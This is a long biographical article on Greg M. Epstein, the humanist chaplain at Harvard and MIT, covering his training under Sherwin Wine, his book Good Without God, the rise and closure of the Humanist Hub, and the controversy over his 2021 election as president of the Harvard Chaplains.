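# Greg M. Epstein: humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, and critic of technology

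## What does a humanist chaplain do, and how did Epstein become one?

Greg M. Epstein is an American humanist chaplain, rabbi and author who does not believe in God. He has been the humanist chaplain at Harvard University since 2005 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2018. He wrote *Good Without God* (2009), an introduction to humanism, and *Tech Agnostic* (2024), a critique of Silicon Valley as a kind of religion. In 2021 the other chaplains at Harvard elected him president of their association.

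Humanism is an ethical outlook that seeks meaning and moral guidance in human life and reason, without a god. The American Humanist Association's definition, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Humanist at Harvard*, describes a progressive outlook that does without the supernatural and holds that people have the "ability and responsibility to lead ethical lives." Atheism doesn't include that responsibility, so an atheist can hold any ethical view or none. A humanist chaplain is a trained counselor and community leader who does for nonreligious people what clergy do for believers.

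People often ask Epstein why an atheist uses a clergy title. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Rebel with a cause* (2009), he answered that a chaplain is a member of the clergy who works outside a formal church, for instance in an army, a hospital or a university. The word is Christian in origin, but Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists have chaplains too. He said that if it was an oxymoron to say that people who had stopped believing still needed care and community, he was proud to be "a walking oxymoron." An atheist can't do the job if its main task is to speak for God, but if the task is to look after people who are away from home and facing big decisions, a nonreligious student may well prefer a chaplain with a similar outlook.

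Early in the job, Epstein (2006) offered Harvard's new students a "home away from home" in *Welcome, Class of 2010!*. Humanists differ over how much to borrow from religion, and elsewhere on the same blog he described two camps that tend to hold the same beliefs about gods and the universe. Those who call themselves secular humanists are more actively opposed to religion. The others, some of whom accept the label "religious humanist," will work with religious liberals and build communities, including chaplaincies, that serve members in some of the ways a church does. Epstein placed himself in the second camp but added that most humanists hardly notice the distinction.

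### One student

In *What It Means To Be Human*, a profile of Epstein for the University of Michigan's alumni magazine, Ross tells the story of Grant Williams, a Harvard student who was leaving the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Williams was unsure whether he could give up God and still claim to be honorable. Then he got hold of Epstein's book *Good Without God* and discovered that Epstein was a chaplain at Harvard. The two began to meet regularly, and Epstein introduced him to other secular students.

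Someone who leaves a close-knit church can lose both an explanation of why to be good and the people to be good with. Williams needed help with both, and a book could supply only the explanation. He remembered that Epstein steered their conversations but gave no prescriptive advice and never cast himself as the teacher. His account describes Epstein's method, but it comes from one grateful student in a friendly magazine, so it can't show how well the method works in general.

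### Tom Ferrick and the Harvard post

Tom Ferrick more or less invented the job in 1974. He had spent eight years as a Catholic chaplain, first at Dartmouth College and then in the University of Massachusetts system, before leaving the priesthood in 1969. From 1971 he led the Boston Ethical Society, a congregation organized around ethics with no creed about God, until it ran out of money to pay him. He then proposed himself to Harvard's association of chaplains, known at the time as the United Ministry.

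The student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, covered the appointment that autumn in *Humanist Ferrick Is Appointed as Chaplain*. In the article, Ferrick said that he had left the Church over its discipline on sexuality, abortion and other contemporary issues, and that he expected a "very modest" response from students. He also called humanism "a viable religion" and "a faith in human experience," wording that was clearly useful for a man asking to join a board of ministers. Epstein usually presents humanism as a secular way of life instead.

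Many at Harvard thought the university was already secular enough. According to Harvard Magazine, Ferrick replied that secular humanism differs from secular pragmatism because it emphasizes ethical behavior. In a HuffPost tribute after Ferrick's death, Epstein wrote that Harvard had accepted him because he asked for no money and people assumed a chaplaincy for atheists and agnostics would fail. The chaplaincy lasted, and Delwiche, in *Humanist Chaplain Remembered as Pioneer of Religious Diversity*, calls it the first university humanist chaplaincy in the world.

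When Ferrick arrived, Harvard had chaplains only for Protestants, Catholics and Jews. He used much of his influence to press the United Ministry to add Hindus, Muslims and Buddhists, on condition that each group accept a duty of mutual respect. He eventually became the body's president. Epstein saw both strategy and generosity in this. Ferrick thought that students who met many faiths would question their own and that some might become humanists, but he also knew that plenty of believers would stay believers, and he wanted common ground with them anyway.

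In 1993 the banker John Loeb read about the small sum on which Ferrick lived and endowed the chaplaincy. The endowment made the post permanent, but money remained short. Epstein was still appealing for donations in 2006 to supplement what he called a very small annual budget, and he told Bardi, in *The Humanist Interview with Greg Epstein*, that neither Harvard nor MIT pays him. Harvard lets the chaplaincy affiliate with the university but neither funds nor controls it.

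Ferrick was also using the phrase "good without God" long before Epstein made it a book title. In 1990, he told the Boston Globe that the ordinary human capacity for love, compassion and sacrifice, independent of theology, proved that people can be good without God (Marquard, 2014, *Thomas Ferrick, 84; Harvards first humanist chaplain*).

### From Queens to Taiwan

Epstein grew up in Flushing, a neighborhood of Queens in New York City, in a family he described to Ross as culturally Jewish and nonreligious, atheist or agnostic "depending on the day." According to Jewish Journal's *No healing the world here* (2008), he still had a bar mitzvah, the Jewish coming-of-age ceremony, in a local congregation of Reform Judaism, a liberal denomination. It seemed to him that everyone there recited the prayers by rote and nobody took the message seriously. He set out to explore everything except Judaism.

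At the University of Michigan, Epstein took a course on Near Eastern religions taught by a charismatic lecturer named Ralph Williams. He soon declared a major in religion, which he saw as a way to study what it is to be human. He thought Buddhism was the most likely source of spiritual enlightenment, so he learned enough Mandarin to spend a summer in Taiwan studying Chan, the Chinese school of Buddhism that became Zen in Japan.

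Epstein told Ross he had gone to look for "something transcendent, something beyond human." He came back convinced that people had created every religion, and that Chan held no special spiritual truth he couldn't find elsewhere. One summer with one school of Buddhism can't prove that about all religions, and Epstein offered it only as a turning point in his own search. He still saw value in religion. People can remake the religions they created, and he would find a rabbi doing roughly that in the suburbs of Detroit.

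Before becoming a chaplain, Epstein earned a bachelor's degree in religion and Chinese in 1999, toured for a year with the rock band Sugar Pill, and recorded two albums with them. He had wanted to express himself through art and music instead of religion. He noticed that many people used music as a substitute for religion, but he told the Harvard Gazette that the rock scene, for all it had to offer, was "not quite that."

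Epstein was somewhat adrift when he met Binyamin Biber, then a student at the International Institute for Secular Humanistic Judaism in Farmington Hills, Michigan. Biber said the career Epstein was describing sounded like a clergy position, though that was odd for someone with no religion, and invited him to a class taught by Sherwin Wine, the institute's best-known teacher.

### Sherwin Wine's Judaism without God

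Wine (1928–2007) founded Humanistic Judaism, a movement that keeps Jewish culture and drops belief in God. He had studied philosophy at Michigan, trained as a Reform rabbi and served as a US Army chaplain in Korea. In 1963 eight families asked him to help them start a Reform congregation outside Detroit. According to *Career Highlights*, a chronology from IISHJ, the institute Wine helped to found, he worked with them on wording services to match their beliefs, and eventually removed the word "God." The Masonic temple where the group met expelled it in 1965. When the congregation put up its own building, it kept the Torah scroll in the library and put a large sculpture of the Hebrew word *adam*, "man" or "people," in the sanctuary.

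The newspapers called Wine an atheist, but he preferred the term "ignosticism." He drew this position from logical positivism, a school of philosophy which holds that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could bear on its truth. An agnostic thinks that whether God exists is a real question without a known answer, whereas Wine thought the concept of God was meaningless because no observation could settle the question.

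Jewish secularists had existed for generations, but Wine added services, liturgy, synagogues and rabbis. The Humanist's *Excerpted from Contemporary Humanistic Judaism* (2025) sets out the movement's doctrine. It treats God as a literary character who matters for understanding Jewish texts but never acted in the world. No commandment binds anyone, so people judge an action by its likely effects on others and on themselves. In a meditation that he wrote for Sabbath services and published in 1985, Wine applied the old problem of evil to Jewish history. He argued that the undeserved suffering of the Jews, above all the Holocaust, makes nonsense of a just and protecting God, and that people must therefore take responsibility for their own fate.

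Epstein enrolled in the institute's rabbinical program that summer. The program began in 1992 and had ordained its first rabbi only in 1999, so the profession had hardly any members. He studied for five years in Michigan and Jerusalem. The program required a master's degree, so he earned one in Judaic studies at the University of Michigan in 2004. He also spent a year on a graduate fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The institute ordained him as a humanist rabbi in 2005.

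Wine's influence on Epstein is clearest in the memorial letter Epstein wrote when Wine died in a car crash. In Humanist Chaplaincy at Harvard's *In Memoriam* (2007), Epstein said that the purpose of Wine's career had always been to build humanist communities, not to oppose God. Those communities would be led by professional humanist clergy who could conduct a wedding or a funeral and sit with the dying. Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, two of the bestselling "New Atheists" who were then attacking religion as false and harmful, had shown what humanists do not believe, but Epstein wanted his readers to build "a positive alternative to traditional religion."

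He also kept some of Wine's theology, in a looser form. In 2008 he told the Jewish Journal that the question "Do you believe in God?" was meaningless because the word "God" can now mean anything. He rejected a bearded deity with 613 commandments but did not object to people using "God" as a name for nature or love. The movement's own teaching is stricter and holds that love is worth praising without calling it God. The difference is partly due to setting, since the movement's rule concerns what a congregation recites together and Epstein was talking about what other people believe. A chaplain who works beside some thirty religious colleagues also has good reason to be relaxed about the word. Epstein also objected to *tikkun olam*, the popular Jewish ideal of repairing the world, because it implies that the world was once whole. He preferred to speak of building the world.

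The obvious weakness of Wine's model was that few people joined. The Los Angeles Times' *Rabbi Sherwin T. Wine, 79; founder of the Humanistic Judaism movement* put the claimed membership at 40,000 in 2007, but a year later the movement's executive director counted about 10,000 adherents in 30 congregations, only six of which had an ordained rabbi. Both figures are tiny compared with the 1.6 million Americans who described themselves as "just Jewish" in a 2000 survey. When Wine's mother was asked whether she was proud of the crowd at one of his gatherings, she said she was, but that many more would come if he believed in God a little bit. The movement's leaders guessed instead that people who reason their way out of religion tend not to join groups.

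### The work at Harvard and MIT

Epstein met Ferrick on a trip to Boston in 2001 and realized that Ferrick's job was the one he wanted. It would let him practice humanism in a community, which was what had drawn him to Wine, and do so among young people who were still deciding who to be. Ferrick hired him as assistant chaplain in 2004, planning for Epstein to succeed him, and retired the following year. MIT's staff page, *Greg Epstein*, therefore lists him as a Harvard chaplain since 2004, while most accounts give 2005, when he took over.

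He was also studying at Harvard Divinity School around that time. A former classmate, who wrote *Harvard's atheist chaplain is no contradiction* for Interfaith America, got to know him in classes there and then became his first intern. Epstein had completed his master's in theological studies by September 2008, when the Jewish Journal listed it among his degrees.

Epstein told that paper that only four students came regularly to his meetings at first. The potential audience was far larger. By 2018 he was citing a Harvard Crimson figure that nearly 40 percent of Harvard College students identified as atheist or agnostic, and a 2012 study that found around half of MIT's students were nonreligious. He did not try to turn them all into committed humanists, which he told Bardi would be "foolish at best and coercive at worst." Students mostly wanted a "caring, non-anxious presence" while they worked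 through practical questions such as which career to aim for, how to find love in a hookup culture, and how to feel secure when the world seems to be changing frighteningly fast.

Epstein often asks students why they want what they are working for. The Tech's *MIT welcomes its first-ever humanist chaplain* (2018) reported him urging students to put as much energy into that question as into classes, startups and job applications. He said that some people he knew had missed out on time with their families because they were so busy earning money. Ferrick had seen the job similarly, as getting students to look beyond personal success. At MIT, Epstein joined Nina Lytton, a student minister, in running a weekly discussion group, open to any student, on how to live a meaningful and ethical life.

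Epstein has had more time for this side of the work since he closed the Humanist Hub, the secular congregation he led in Cambridge until 2018. Part of that work is now the Harvard-MIT Humanist Student Fellowship, which he convenes. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Greg M. Epstein*, the program offers a stipend to undergraduate and graduate students, both humanists and sympathizers, and gives them a chance to think about who they hope to become and how to live.

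## What did Good Without God argue, and why did the congregation that followed it close?

In *Good Without God*, published in November 2009, Epstein sets out to explain why nonbelievers can be good and how they can go about it. He refuses at the start to debate whether people can be good without God, writing that millions are and that doubting it is prejudice.

The subtitle of *Good Without God* is *What a Billion Nonreligious People Do Believe*. According to Kirkus Reviews, these are the "nearly one billion" people worldwide who claim to be nonreligious, including some 40 million Americans. Epstein defines Humanist, a word he capitalizes, so broadly that anyone who identifies as an atheist, an agnostic, a deist, "spiritual" or "nothing" could probably count as one. But the beliefs in the book are those of a movement much smaller than the billion in its subtitle. Ross and Epstein's staff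 page at MIT both call the book a New York Times bestseller, but neither says which list it was on.

### Why be good?

Epstein starts from evolution. According to *MyNotes* (2024), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, he relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose that each of two strangers can pay $1 to give the other $3. Each saves a dollar by refusing, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, they miss the $2 each would have gained if both had paid. If they meet only once, refusing is the rational choice. If they keep meeting, paying can be the better choice, because each can respond to what the other did last time.

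Epstein lists five ways in which evolution could have favored cooperation. People help their relatives and those who can return the favor. They also help strangers, expecting that someone else will help them. Networks such as churches let people cooperate, and groups whose members make sacrifices can outcompete groups whose members don't. People can also imagine themselves in someone else's place. Anyone who wants help from others has to take their interests into account, which he sees as the insight behind the golden rule.

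Evolution explains why people are often good, but not why they should be, since it also made them selfish and brutal. Competition between groups can reward kindness to insiders along with cruelty to outsiders. Epstein admits the brutality and rejects Social Darwinism, which treats the struggle for survival as a model for society. He describes humanism as an active choice to put dignity first whenever possible.

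Epstein takes much of his account of dignity from his teacher, Sherwin Wine. A person with dignity is self-aware, takes responsibility for their own life, doesn't look for an identity in possessions, and behaves in a way worth imitating. Wine added obligations to be reliable and generous. Epstein considered happiness and self-fulfillment as the purpose of life but found both too self-centered. He describes dignity as including awareness of other people's humanity and one's own vulnerability, and says it feels good enough to motivate people strongly.

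Epstein's argument depends heavily on that last claim, because he gives someone who can cheat unseen and doesn't miss the feeling of dignity little other reason to stop.

### The believers' objection

Many believers would object that only God can supply moral obligation. In Jewish Journal's *When good people do not believe in God* (2009), the reviewer Jonathan Kirsch suggested that the book's most controversial claim was that "no morality is timeless and eternal." Religious believers often insist that some things are always wrong. Epstein answers that without a timeless code, nobody can pretend that euthanasia, abortion or capital punishment has an easy solution, so people will have to argue these questions out. Still, he seems to treat one principle as fixed, since he quotes the Humanist Manifesto's commitment to treat each person as having inherent worth and dignity.

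The Kirkus reviewer recalls an older reply from Socrates, who asked whether God loves something because it is good or whether it is good because God loves it. In the first case, it would be good without God. Theologians often respond that goodness belongs to God's nature, so the puzzle doesn't settle the question. Epstein also argues, more practically, that God may not be what motivates many pious people to behave well.

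A Christian reviewer in Deeper Waters' *Book Plunge* countered Epstein's remarks about Hitler and religion by pointing out that Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot were atheists. This does little to weaken Epstein's argument, because he claims only that atheists can be good. In 2007 he had written that there were decent people and "sick criminals" on both sides.

Epstein's practical ethics relies heavily on the golden rule. The sharpest criticism of this came from Carothers, a sympathetic reader who reviewed the book for the student weekly The Harvard Independent and thought people who never punish anyone "get walked all over." Epstein had written that "winners don't punish," citing American help in rebuilding Germany and Japan, but Carothers noted that the help came after a crushing war. Carothers also imagined a member of the Taliban who sincerely hopes that society would punish him if he ever committed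 a homosexual act, and who therefore punishes others for it. Epstein could reply that respect for dignity comes before the golden rule and excludes such cruelty, but then his ethics would depend less on the rule than he suggests.

### Why the book ends with a call for communities

Epstein would adopt a religious precept if it helps people live well, and he evaluates the Ten Commandments by that standard. He also wants to work with believers. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Good Without God*, he treats liberal Christians and Jews as natural allies, though he sometimes seems impatient for them to admit that they no longer believe in a transcendent God.

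Epstein thinks people turn to religion largely for a moral community, rituals and a shared culture. If so, atheists won't draw those people away by refuting religious claims. He writes that science can help a hospital choose which medicine to give, but it "won't come and visit us in the hospital."

Much of the final chapter is about ceremonies. In the part that The Humanist reprinted as *Book Excerpt*, Epstein describes baby namings at which friends become "guideparents" and weddings at which the guests promise to support the couple. He also recalls a fan of his old band who was appalled that he was leaving to study religion, because "music is religion!" Epstein later decided that a concert is not a community, since fans of the same band rarely help one another live well.

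Epstein ends the book by asking readers to start humanist communities. The book led at least one reader to join him as an organizer. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *True nonbeliever*, Chris Stedman, an atheist working for an interfaith group, received an early copy from his Muslim boss and was working alongside Epstein within a year.

### "Atheist fundamentalists"

Epstein's appeal to build something came partly out of a dispute with the New Atheists. In March 2007, shortly before a conference for the 30th anniversary of Harvard's humanist chaplaincy, a wire story quoted him calling Richard Dawkins, Sam Harris and other New Atheists "atheist fundamentalists." The story, which the Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Atheists feuding with atheists* (2007), also included his complaint that they were rigid and intolerant.

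Atheist bloggers were furious, and one of them, Brian Flemming, demanded an apology. In long replies on Harvard Blogs (2007), Epstein said that he had put "fundamentalists" in scare quotes and did not think the New Atheists were actual fundamentalists. A 2009 profile in Orlando Weekly reproduces the phrase from his press release with the inner quotation marks, though it is still critical with them. Epstein would not apologize, at least until Harris apologized for calling it a "ludicrous obscenity" when parents take their children to church. After the conference, he told a reporter that Harris's talk of science destroying religion sounded "dangerously close to fundamentalism."

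Christopher Hitchens answered in Religion News Service's *Some Ask if Atheists Are the New Fundamentalists* (2007) that the New Atheists were committed to free inquiry and testing evidence, and that holding those convictions strongly did not make them fundamentalists. He was right that the word didn't fit, and Phil Zuckerman, a sociologist who had his own complaints about the New Atheists, also considered it a misnomer.

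Epstein agreed with Dawkins that the bestsellers had done a lot to revive organized nonbelief, but he asked what else the New Atheism had achieved. He asked what institutions it had built, and "What hungry children has it fed?" By the time the book came out, he had softened his tone, and he wrote that he admired the New Atheists for trying to right religious wrongs and for helping young people be open about not believing.

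Other atheists disliked his solution. The biologist and blogger PZ Myers told the 2009 profile's author that people can be good without God and equally "good without rituals." Tom Flynn, who edited the secular humanist magazine Free Inquiry, said that many secular humanists had left religion partly to escape a community's tight control and were "not eager to step back" into such a community. A reviewer of *Good Without God* in The Secular Frontier asked why anyone with good friends and a stimulating life should get companionship and support from a single source.

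Epstein replies that congregations, clergy and rituals "evolved because people needed them," and that weddings and funerals are older than any existing major religion. This is a good defense of occasional ceremonies but a weaker answer to Flynn, because Flynn's individualists might happily attend a humanist wedding and still not want to see the same people every Sunday.

### The Humanist Hub

Epstein began testing his idea before the Hub existed. The Forward's *In the Search for an Alternative to God, One Rabbi Offers Some Answers* describes an earlier center, which occupied three rooms in a third-floor walk-up in Harvard Square when he was 34. Its Sunday meetings were full, mostly of older professionals from around Boston. He said the budget had grown from $28,000 in 2005 to about $250,000, from some 200 donors. The average was roughly $1,250 per donor, which is a lot to ask for every year.

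The Humanist Hub opened nearby in December 2013 in a 3,200-square-foot space. An announcement on Meetup promised a keynote by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a national think tank to help build secular congregations across the United States. The Hub grew to hundreds of attendees a week and, at its peak, 11 staff. It had meditation and book groups, and its volunteers joined interfaith projects to pack meals for Boston families who were short of food, which gave Epstein a partial answer to his question about hungry children.

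Greene, in *The Variety of Irreligious Experience*, a survey of Boston's humanist groups, found something going on at the Hub almost every night. It had a Sunday school for children up to 11 and a house rock band that played some songs Epstein had co-written. By then, most of the people who came were in their late 20s and 30s. Assistant chaplains trained at the Hub and left to found chaplaincies at Stanford, Yale and Tufts.

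Harvard's student newspapers also covered the congregation. In 2014, Agrawal reported in The Harvard Independent on a Super Bowl party that doubled as an anti-Super Bowl party for members who objected to football. One member, who had once been scared even to Google anything about secularism, said that the Hub had provided a wonderful community but that its members were "overwhelmingly well educated, well-off financially, and white." The Harvard Crimson visited in 2016 and found four undergraduates at the start of a discussion on vegetarianism, though more arrived later. Someone there said much the same about secular people in general. Epstein told Bardi that the staff met constantly to discuss how to reach a broader range of people, but that they still failed more often than they succeeded.

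### Why it closed

By Epstein's count on the MIT page, the congregation met more than 1,000 times between 2013 and 2018, or about four times a week. Donations had to cover the whole budget. Epstein told Ross that the congregational model takes "an enormous investment of human resources," and that even many traditional religions are struggling to keep it up. He had worked many 80-hour weeks on fundraising and administration.

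Ross spreads those weeks over the Hub's "13-year run," which almost certainly covers the whole organization under Epstein's leadership. He took over the chaplaincy in 2005, thirteen years before the closure, and told Bardi that "Humanist Chaplaincy at Harvard" was the Hub's former name. The Pluralism Project's *Humanist Chaplaincy at Harvard & MIT* (2021) dates the Hub to 2013–2018, so the congregation lasted about five years in its Harvard Square home.

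Epstein's explanation of the closure changed somewhat over time. In July 2017 he was still telling an audience that living in a community was the only way for nonreligious people to offer a meaningful alternative to theistic religion (The Chautauquan Daily, 2017). In the 2018 interview with Bardi, he described a reorganization to make room for his new duties at MIT, with public events about once a month, and said he dreamed of buying a permanent building near the campus. He also criticized Harris again, for supporting the political scientist Charles Murray's "racially problematic" ideas, and worried that the Hub might lose donors over it. The congregation shut down that year. According to a 2021 newspaper profile, reprinted in Christ Church's *The New Chief Chaplain at Harvard* (2021), he closed it to concentrate on campus relationships. The MIT page adds that "a decisive factor" was his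 conclusion that technology already served many young people as a kind of congregation.

These reasons are compatible, but all of them come from Epstein, and the figures best support the one about the labor and money required. Local competition probably hurt too. Greene counted six kinds of congregation in the Boston area that a humanist might join and suspected there were too many for all to thrive. Secular congregations were also struggling elsewhere. Hot Air's *Building a church without God was never going to be easy* (2019) reports that attendance fell after a promising start and that nearly half the chapters in one network had fizzled out.

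The Hub's attendance is decent evidence, against Myers and Flynn, that some nonbelievers want a congregation. It doesn't show whether enough of them will pay for one and do the work, which the book's closing appeal also depended on. By 2018, Epstein told Ross, he was no longer convinced that secular humanist congregations were the answer.

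## What did it mean that Harvard's chaplains elected an atheist as president?

In the spring of 2021, three years after the Humanist Hub closed, the Harvard Chaplains unanimously elected Epstein president of their association. He took office in the last week of August, just as the New York Times published a story about him. Some accounts, including one by a group of sociologists in The Conversation, therefore date the vote to August.

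### The vote and the job

According to The Harvard Crimson, a small nominating committee talks to possible candidates for president of the chaplains and asks if they are willing to stand. If a nominee agrees, the whole group holds a verbal vote. Kathleen Reed, the Lutheran chaplain who led the committee in 2021, told the Times that Epstein was its first choice. According to the Times story, which Boston.com reprinted, the committee also included a Christian Scientist, an evangelical and a Bahá'í.

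Pete Williamson, an evangelical chaplain, described in Christianity Today how about 30 chaplains joined a Zoom call and voted on a slate of officers for the coming year, with very little discussion. Nobody seems to have stood against Epstein, so the unanimous result shows that no one minded enough to vote no, but not how enthusiastic the voters were. The Catholic chaplains voted for him even though their center had worried in April about the message his election would send.

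The president chairs monthly meetings, does other administrative work and acts as a go-between for the chaplains and Harvard's administration, but has no authority over what other chaplains teach or do. William Kelly, the senior Catholic chaplain, told the Crimson that the chaplains mainly look for someone "willing to put in the time."

The association has little money for a president to control. In *‘We Can Do Better’*, a report on the chaplains' working conditions in the spring of 2024, Brennan and Yoon found that Harvard gave them a $10,000 budget for interfaith events and paid their president a stipend. Until about a decade earlier, the chaplains had each paid Harvard $200 a year to serve. They shared one small office, and many wanted a larger place to meet. Epstein had recently given up a Cambridge office that he said rented for about $100,000 a year. He recalled that people had been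 discussing an interfaith space throughout his 20 years at Harvard, and the fact that they still lacked one suggests that the president has little power.

### Who the chaplains are

Harvard has two tiers of campus ministry. The university pays the staff of Memorial Church, a Protestant church whose minister, the Episcopal priest Matthew Ichihashi Potts, is the closest thing Harvard has to a university chaplain. The other chaplains mostly depend on their own traditions for support, though Harvard pays its Muslim chaplain. The atheist blog Why Evolution Is True (2021) described the two tiers in a correction, after a reader who worked at Harvard objected to its earlier post about a "chief chaplain."

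Each chaplaincy is independent. A Catholic priest answers to the Catholic Church, and a Hillel rabbi answers to Hillel, the Jewish campus organization. Neither needs the chaplains' president to approve a service or a sermon.

Press reports put the number of chaplains at either 30 or 40. According to Williamson, about 30 people voted, but the association had about 40 members from roughly 25 traditions, which largely explains the discrepancy. In June 2026 the Harvard Chaplains directory listed 45 people under 28 chaplaincies, so 30 is also roughly the number of traditions. Five of the 45 worked for InterVarsity, the evangelical student ministry that employs Williamson. Epstein was the only humanist listed.

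### How a rotating post became a national story

The Times headline was "The New Chief Chaplain at Harvard? An Atheist." The story began with the Puritans who founded Harvard to educate ministers, which made the election look like the end of Harvard's long move away from God. The Times also reported that an organization of chaplains had elected Epstein and that he would "coordinate" its activities. But the phrase that spread was "chief chaplain," which sounds like the boss of the other chaplains. Deseret News opened its story with "Harvard has a new chief chaplain."

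Some reports went further and put Epstein in charge of the Divinity School, according to The New Yorker, and the Daily Mail seemed to imply that he would lead the entire university. A Harvard rabbi read the New Yorker passage aloud at an online event that September, which JNS covered in *Election of atheist Harvard chaplain to leadership role*. Epstein told the audience that his election did not signal a "secularist turn" by Harvard or its chaplains.

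The objections started months after the vote. Austin (2021) noted in *Why Harvard chaplains chose an ‘atheist’ to represent them* that people complained on social media only after the news reports appeared. Even Lomperis (2021), a conservative Christian critic of the coverage, denied in *Why Harvard’s Atheist Chaplain Matters Less, and More, than You Think* that Epstein had a new job as chaplain or was in charge of the other chaplains.

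Two student editors at The Harvard Crimson, Christina Xiao and Ruby Huang, denied that the election was national news. In a dissent from the paper's editorial, they wrote that the nominating committee had done its job, as it had many times before, and they doubted that the Times would have covered the same vote at almost any other school. Harvard's name surely helped attract coverage, but it would be unusual anywhere for a group made up almost entirely of clergy who believe in God to pick an atheist to represent them. The editors also wanted Harvard to support Epstein publicly for the sake of its nonreligious students, so they did think the election mattered on campus.

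### Catholics and evangelicals disagree among themselves

The Harvard Catholic Center received many emails asking whether Epstein would have a leading role in its chaplaincy. On August 29 it published a statement against what it called "spin." Its spokesman, Nico Quesada, said in Catholic News Agency's *Harvard Catholic Center responds to ‘spin’ on atheist chaplain* that the job was purely administrative and that Epstein would represent the group's views, not his own. Xiao and Huang found this callous because it treated the first atheist president as a minor detail. Quesada described the powers of the office correctly, but the center's own worry in April had been about symbolism, so it knew that the post was more than administrative.

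Two days later Robert Barron, then an auxiliary bishop of Los Angeles, attacked the chaplains who had voted for Epstein. He called the vote a "complete and abject surrender," according to Catholic News Agency's *Bishop Barron*. He blamed two centuries in which religious people had treated one doctrine after another as optional, until even belief in God no longer mattered. He argued that the word "religion" means nothing if an atheist counts as a chaplain.

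That argument works only if voting for Epstein meant endorsing his beliefs, and Williamson's account contradicts this. Williamson believes that Jesus is the only way to salvation and said so in the article explaining his vote. The association never asks its members to agree on doctrine, so he could vote for an atheist without conceding anything about God. He also hoped his vote would help build the trust evangelicals need from other members if they want a place in a mixed group. Harvard had largely excluded evangelicals from its religious life a few decades earlier, and friends of his at other universities still faced suspicion or open hostility.

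Williamson had practical reasons too. Epstein had worked with InterVarsity's staff on service trips to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and cosponsored events with them. He sought out their views, and his chaplaincy didn't try to turn students into atheists. Another voting chaplain, whom JNS did not name, had heard from constituents who suggested firing that chaplain for supporting humanism. Interfaith America reported that the prominent evangelical pastor Tim Keller got a number of heated replies when he congratulated Epstein on Twitter.

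Michael Brown, a Christian radio host, compared the election to putting an evangelist in charge of a university's atheist club. But an atheist club promotes a shared view, while Harvard's chaplains disagree on fundamental beliefs. A better comparison would be a Christian chairing a council that also includes atheists, Jews and Muslims.

Matthew Schmitz, senior editor of the religious journal First Things, told JNS that choosing an atheist showed "contempt" for religion and was dangerous to the country, given Harvard's influence. He also said that a chaplain could deny the resurrection but could not challenge progressive politics, citing Daniel Patrick Moloney, a Catholic chaplain at MIT who had to resign over comments about George Floyd, the Black man Minneapolis police killed in 2020.

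Moloney's case supports Schmitz's point about political limits, but it happened at another university and did not involve Harvard's association. Josh Good of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, was much less worried. He found an atheist chaplain "a bit of an oxymoron" but saw a problem only if Epstein used the position to try to do away with belief in God. The position gave Epstein very little power to do that.

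### Epstein's politics

Conservatives had more reason to worry about Epstein's politics than about his atheism. During the 2020 election he was national chair of Humanists for Biden and led its council advising the campaign on behalf of humanists, atheists and agnostics. He also belonged to the rabbinic cabinet of J Street, a liberal lobbying group on Israel, and JNS found that he followed the Democratic line on most issues on Twitter. When he announced his presidency, he thanked his humanist allies in US politics, which he called "my true religion," a remark JNS took as a joke.

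Before his election, Epstein had been the chaplains' vice president and had appeared as an expert on the first three seasons of *Married at First Sight*, a reality television show in which strangers marry when they first meet. His strong partisan views could make conservative colleagues uneasy, but they knew his record when they voted for him.

### Who came next

Epstein's term as president of the Harvard Chaplains had ended by December 2023, though some biographies still call him president. That month the chaplains held a vigil for victims of the war between Israel and Hamas. *Harvard Affiliates Grieve Deaths in Israel-Hamas War at Interfaith Vigil* (Amponsah and Haidar, 2023) and *‘It is an act of courage to stand with others.’* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) both name Tammy McLeod as president. Epstein closed the vigil as humanist chaplain, urging people to grieve for those outside their own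 group.

The handover probably took place in the summer of 2023. Quesada had said that the term was one year, sometimes extended by another, and Williamson said that presidents normally serve two years. A two-year term from August 2021 would fit an April listing for Memorial Church's *Morning Prayers* (2023), which still identified McLeod only as a Harvard chaplain.

McLeod works for Cru, an evangelical organization. This counts against Schmitz's theory, because a group with contempt for traditional Christianity would be unlikely to choose an evangelical as its next president. She still held the post in July 2025, when the university made Rabbi Getzel Davis its first director of interfaith engagement. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard appoints Rabbi Getzel Davis as inaugural director of interfaith engagement* (2025), Davis joined the university's staff to run programs on religious literacy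 and dialogue. His appointment changed how Harvard itself handles religion more than Epstein's election had.

### Did the election reflect a less religious country?

The Times presented Epstein's election as part of the rise of the "nones," Americans who identify with no religion. The sociologists in The Conversation agreed and argued that the election reflected the growing visibility and acceptance of nonreligious people. They put the nones at 7 percent of the population in 1970 and more than 25 percent in 2021.

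Pew Research Center's *About Three-in-Ten U.S. Adults Are Now Religiously Unaffiliated* drew on a survey of 3,937 people that ended on August 25, the day before the Times story. It reported that 29 percent of adults had no religious affiliation, up 10 points in a decade, and that the rise showed no sign of slowing.

Acceptance of atheists had grown less than their numbers. In a 2014 survey the sociologists cited, 44 percent of Americans said they would not want their child to marry an atheist, and the figure had barely changed by 2019. The sociologists thought this distrust helped explain the fuss over Epstein.

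The rise has since slowed or stopped. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* puts the nones at 28 percent of adults in the first half of 2026, and PRRI's *Who Are Religiously Unaffiliated Americans?* found the same share in 2025. Gallup's figures are lower but were still rising in 2025, when the nones reached a record 24 percent after four years at 21 or 22 percent, according to Christianity Daily's *Gallup*. But Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any generation Pew can track has become more religious in recent years.

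Harvard students are far less religious than students nationally. In The Pluralism Project's *Religion and Interfaith Engagement at Harvard (2025)*, 46 percent of those who entered in 2023 were atheist or agnostic, against about 19 percent nationally. That helps explain why Harvard has work for a humanist chaplain, but not why the chaplains elected Epstein president. Protestants were only 6 percent of the same class, yet the chaplains had an evangelical president that year. Before Epstein, they had chosen a rabbi, a Lutheran minister and another evangelical. Williamson wrote that the chaplains don't pick a president to show whose tradition is "ascendant," and this record supports his claim.

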